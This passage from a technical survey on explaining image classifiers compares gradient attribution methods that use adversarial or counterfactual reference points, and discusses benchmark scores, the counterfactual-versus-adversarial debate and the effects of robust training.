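4. Add up the class-score gradient times the change in each pixel, going back along these steps from the final image to the original.

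The final image is the reference point, which they call GradCF. In practice they average the heatmaps over several guides.

Zhuo and Ge argue that GradCF stays close to the data, unlike the result of an ordinary attack. But the search doesn't require this, because it compares only the activity in one layer. They acknowledge that the method differs from an attack only in that it doesn't limit how far the image may change. They describe GradCF as neither a standard counterfactual explanation nor an adversarial attack.

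One test on ImageNet photographs with Inception-v3 measured how well each heatmap separated the object from the background, using outlines drawn by people. IG² scored 0.805, Expected Gradients 0.666 and IG from a black image 0.536, where 1 is perfect. On maps of silicon wafer defects, replacing the black reference with GradCF raised this score from 0.732 to 0.845 on a straight path, and switching to the curved path added only 0.004. The curved path helped more in a test that restores the most relevant pixels first, raising the score from 0.842 to 0.898. Neither experiment included an ordinary adversarial input as the reference, so they don't show whether the guide image helps.

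The user still has to choose the guide's class, and this choice affects the heatmaps. For photographs with distracting objects, guides from closely related classes scored 0.905 and guides from unrelated classes scored 0.864. For photographs with plain backgrounds, unrelated classes were better, at 0.781 compared with 0.755. This dependence is reasonable if the user wants to explain a specific contrast, such as why the network classified a digit as a 5 and not a 6, though the user rather than the model then determines the reference.

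### Attacks that transfer between networks

Some adversarial inputs are transferable, meaning that they also fool networks other than the one they were made for. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, propose that transferable attacks give better explanations. Their method, AttEXplore++, runs such an attack on the image, then uses the final image as the reference point and the attack's steps as the path. At each step, it multiplies the change in each pixel by the gradient of the training loss. The attack is either MIG, which uses Integrated Gradients to choose its direction, or GRA, which uses gradients at the current image and at points around it.

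They compared it with eleven methods, including its predecessor AttEXplore, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and five networks. These are the insertion and deletion scores for three of the networks:

| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.198 / 0.030 | 0.123 / 0.032 | 0.481 / 0.176 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.293 / 0.021 | 0.233 / 0.018 | 0.643 / 0.112 |
| IG | 0.227 / 0.027 | 0.112 / 0.023 | 0.530 / 0.172 |
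| BIG | 0.357 / 0.036 | 0.227 / 0.040 | 0.527 / 0.176 |
| AGI | 0.423 / 0.042 | 0.379 / 0.045 | 0.608 / 0.166 |
| AttEXplore | 0.461 / 0.029 | 0.412 / 0.031 | 0.588 / 0.129 |
| AttEXplore++ | 0.534 / 0.050 | 0.438 / 0.035 | 0.637 / 0.175 |

AttEXplore++ had the highest insertion score on every network except MaxViT-T, where SmoothGrad was slightly ahead. The deletion scores of AttEXplore++ were worse than those of AttEXplore and SmoothGrad on all five networks. Zhu and colleagues treat insertion as the main test, for the same reason as Pan and colleagues. But Picard and colleagues found that most of the insertion score comes from images far from the data, so a high insertion score alone isn't a strong argument for a reference point.

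The scores also vary a lot between studies. The plain gradient's insertion score on Inception-v3 was 0.537 in Pan and colleagues' experiment and 0.198 here, although both used ImageNet. AGI had a better insertion score than BIG on all five networks, but BIG did better in Wang and colleagues' tests with boxes.

The evidence that transferability itself helps is mixed. On MaxViT-T, an ordinary attack gave an insertion score of 0.540, and only one of the seven transferable attacks in the comparison, GRA, did better. Transferable attacks may also leave out the peculiarities of the network being explained, as may counterfactuals on which many models agree.

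### Sensitivity and contribution

Users of a heatmap may want to know which small changes to the input would alter the score, or what in the input produced it. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* treats these as separate tasks, the first for counterfactual explanations and the second for feature attributions. An attribution with an adversarial reference point uses a change that would alter the score to determine what produced it.

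The earlier function $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$, with $x_2$ always zero in the data, shows how the answers differ. At the input (1, 0), the nearest root is (0.9, −0.3), which gives 10% of the relevance to $x_1$ and 90% to $x_2$. This split describes the model's sensitivity, but this input's score came entirely from $x_1$.

The methods above have this problem to different degrees. If there are only two classes and the sign of $f$ decides between them, BIG gives the same shares of 10% and 90%. AGI moves both features by the same amount, so it ends at (0.75, −0.25) and gives 25% and 75%. The IG² search ends at (0.9, −0.3) if the layer retains only the score, even if the guide is the real input (0, 0). If the layer keeps the two features separate, the search ends at (0, 0) and all the relevance goes to $x_1$.

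In the manipulated loan model of Anders and colleagues, the nearest root exposes the dangerous sensitivity to the tax feature but makes gender look negligible, so it would mislead an applicant who wants to know whether the bank discriminated. An adversarial reference point suits an auditor looking for weaknesses in a model, but not someone who wants to know why the model made a particular decision.

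### Whether counterfactuals and adversarial inputs differ in kind

Rejecting the nearest point across the boundary as a reference because it is adversarial might seem odd if that point is a legitimate counterfactual. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reviews the debate about whether the two are the same thing. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning in 2017, described an adversarial input as "a counterfactual by a different name", but they also saw differences in how each field measures distance and in how realistic the results are.

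*Semantics and explanation* rejects both differences as definitions, because an unsuitable distance still yields a possible explanation and attacks also work in the physical world. On this view, the difference is what the features mean to people. A loan applicant understands "a higher salary" but not a list of pixel changes, so explaining deep networks will require interpreting their hidden layers.

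The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by their aims. An attacker wants a change that nobody notices and often goes far past the decision boundary, while a counterfactual should be realistic and, ideally, something the person can act on.

Freiesleben objects that users' aims vary, so they can't define the difference between counterfactuals and adversarial inputs. He also points out that adversarial inputs can involve changes to meaningful features, as when an applicant gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets. He proposes that an adversarial input must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may or may not be. A perfect digit classifier would never be wrong, so it would have no adversarial inputs, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that resembles a given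 3.

He also draws a smaller distinction, about how close each must be to the original input. A counterfactual has to be the closest alternative, because otherwise it may contain changes that had no effect. If an applicant sees an alternative with both a higher salary and a different gender, gender looks like a reason for the decision even if the salary alone would have been enough. An adversarial input only has to be close enough for the attack to work.

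Under Freiesleben's definition, an adversarial input must be misclassified, which depends on the true label. A root search uses only the model's output, so it can't avoid adversarial points by itself. The same point can therefore be both a valid counterfactual and an adversarial input. Freiesleben leaves open whether a better measure of distance would produce fewer adversarial inputs. It would in the two-feature example, because if we measured each change relative to how much the feature varies in the data, any change to $x_2$ would be infinitely large and the nearest root would be (0, 0).

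*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares the algorithms instead of the definitions. It identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, derives upper bounds on the distance between their solutions, and checks these bounds on real datasets.

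### Adversarial patterns as features of the data

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made a stronger case for adversarial reference points in 2019, though they weren't writing about explanations. According to Freiesleben's summary, they showed that adversarial inputs arise from patterns in the training data that are highly predictive but not robust. A network can use these patterns even though people don't, so a noisy heatmap might be correct even if people can't read it.

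Even then, the nearest root can give the wrong shares. Suppose $x_2$ is such a pattern, with a value of 0.1 in every example of the class and −0.1 in all others, while $x_1$ is 1 or −1. The classes are equally common, so the average input is (0, 0), with a score of 0. The input (1, 0.1) has a score of 1.3. Relative to the average input, $x_1$ contributes 1 and $x_2$ contributes 0.3, or 23%. The nearest root is (0.87, −0.29), where $x_2$ is almost three times as far below zero as it ever is in the data. Using this root again gives $x_2$ 90% of the relevance.

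Later work also suggests that predictive patterns don't fully explain adversarial inputs. Under Gorton and Lewis's superposition hypothesis, these inputs arise from interference between features inside the network. A perturbation that exploits this interference need not resemble anything in the data.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) found in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 were more sensitive to random changes off the data manifold than to changes along it. This suggests that much of their sensitivity is unrelated to how real images vary. However, they estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, which may discard faint but predictive patterns. Such patterns would count as off the manifold, so the result doesn't rule out Ilyas and colleagues' explanation.

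### What robust training changes

Robust training can bring the two answers closer together by changing the model. In the original two-feature example, a penalty on the size of the gradient would reduce the weight of $x_2$ to zero, because $x_2$ never varies and its weight doesn't help fit the data. The nearest root would then be (0, 0), and $x_1$ would get all the relevance. Srinivas and colleagues argue more generally that a robustness penalty conflicts with accuracy for changes along the manifold, but not for changes perpendicular to it.

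They also prove that, for very small random changes, the share of a model's sensitivity that is off the manifold equals the share of the squared gradient that is perpendicular to the manifold. For the weights 1 and 3, both shares are 90%. Reducing the off-manifold share of sensitivity therefore turns the gradient towards the manifold.

Adversarial training can also remove a predictive feature. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) shows that if an attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, training against the attack tends to shrink the weights of features that are weak relative to $\varepsilon$. In the example with $x_2$ at 0.1 or −0.1, an attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ could flip the sign of $x_2$ but not of $x_1$.

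For a linear score, this attack can change the output by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and penalising that sum tends to set many weights to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to two-layer ReLU networks, using a training objective closely related to adversarial training. It proves that as the data and the network grow and $\varepsilon$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach an optimal classifier that balances simplicity against a small average sum of absolute slopes.

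Wang and colleagues measured the distance between the gradient at the input and the gradient at the nearest adversarial input. On ImageNet, the average distance fell from 8.48 in a standard ResNet-50 to 0.41 in a robust one, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 59.9 to 1.23. The gradients can't all have been scaled to length 1, because such vectors are never more than 2 apart, so these drops overstate the improvement in direction if robust training also shortens the gradients. Still, the two gradients are nearly the same in the robust networks, so Wang and colleagues recommend ordinary IG for them instead of a boundary search, which takes much more computation.

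Robust gradients also look more meaningful. Srinivas and colleagues compared them with gradients from a diffusion model, which point towards more typical images of a class. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose as they strengthened the robustness penalty to a moderate level, then fell. Beyond that level, the networks also became insensitive to changes along the manifold, and their accuracy dropped sharply. They also added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits as a distraction. Relative to noise on the digit, noise on the letter affected the robust network much less than the standard one.

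This makes it more likely that the nearest boundary point of a robust network differs visibly from the input, but doesn't guarantee it. The robust ImageNet network in Wang and colleagues' table was trained against changes of length 3. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour photograph, shifts each value by only about two steps on the 0 to 255 scale. A network could withstand every such change and still have an adversarial root slightly further away.

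Robust training also has drawbacks. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that it reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The heatmaps became sparser and more stable under random noise, but they changed more relative to changes in the network's output. Blurring the activity in an early layer during adversarial training reduced this instability, and 65 people rated the resulting heatmaps as more sufficient and trustworthy. But these heatmaps explain the retrained network, so they can't show why the original network made a decision.
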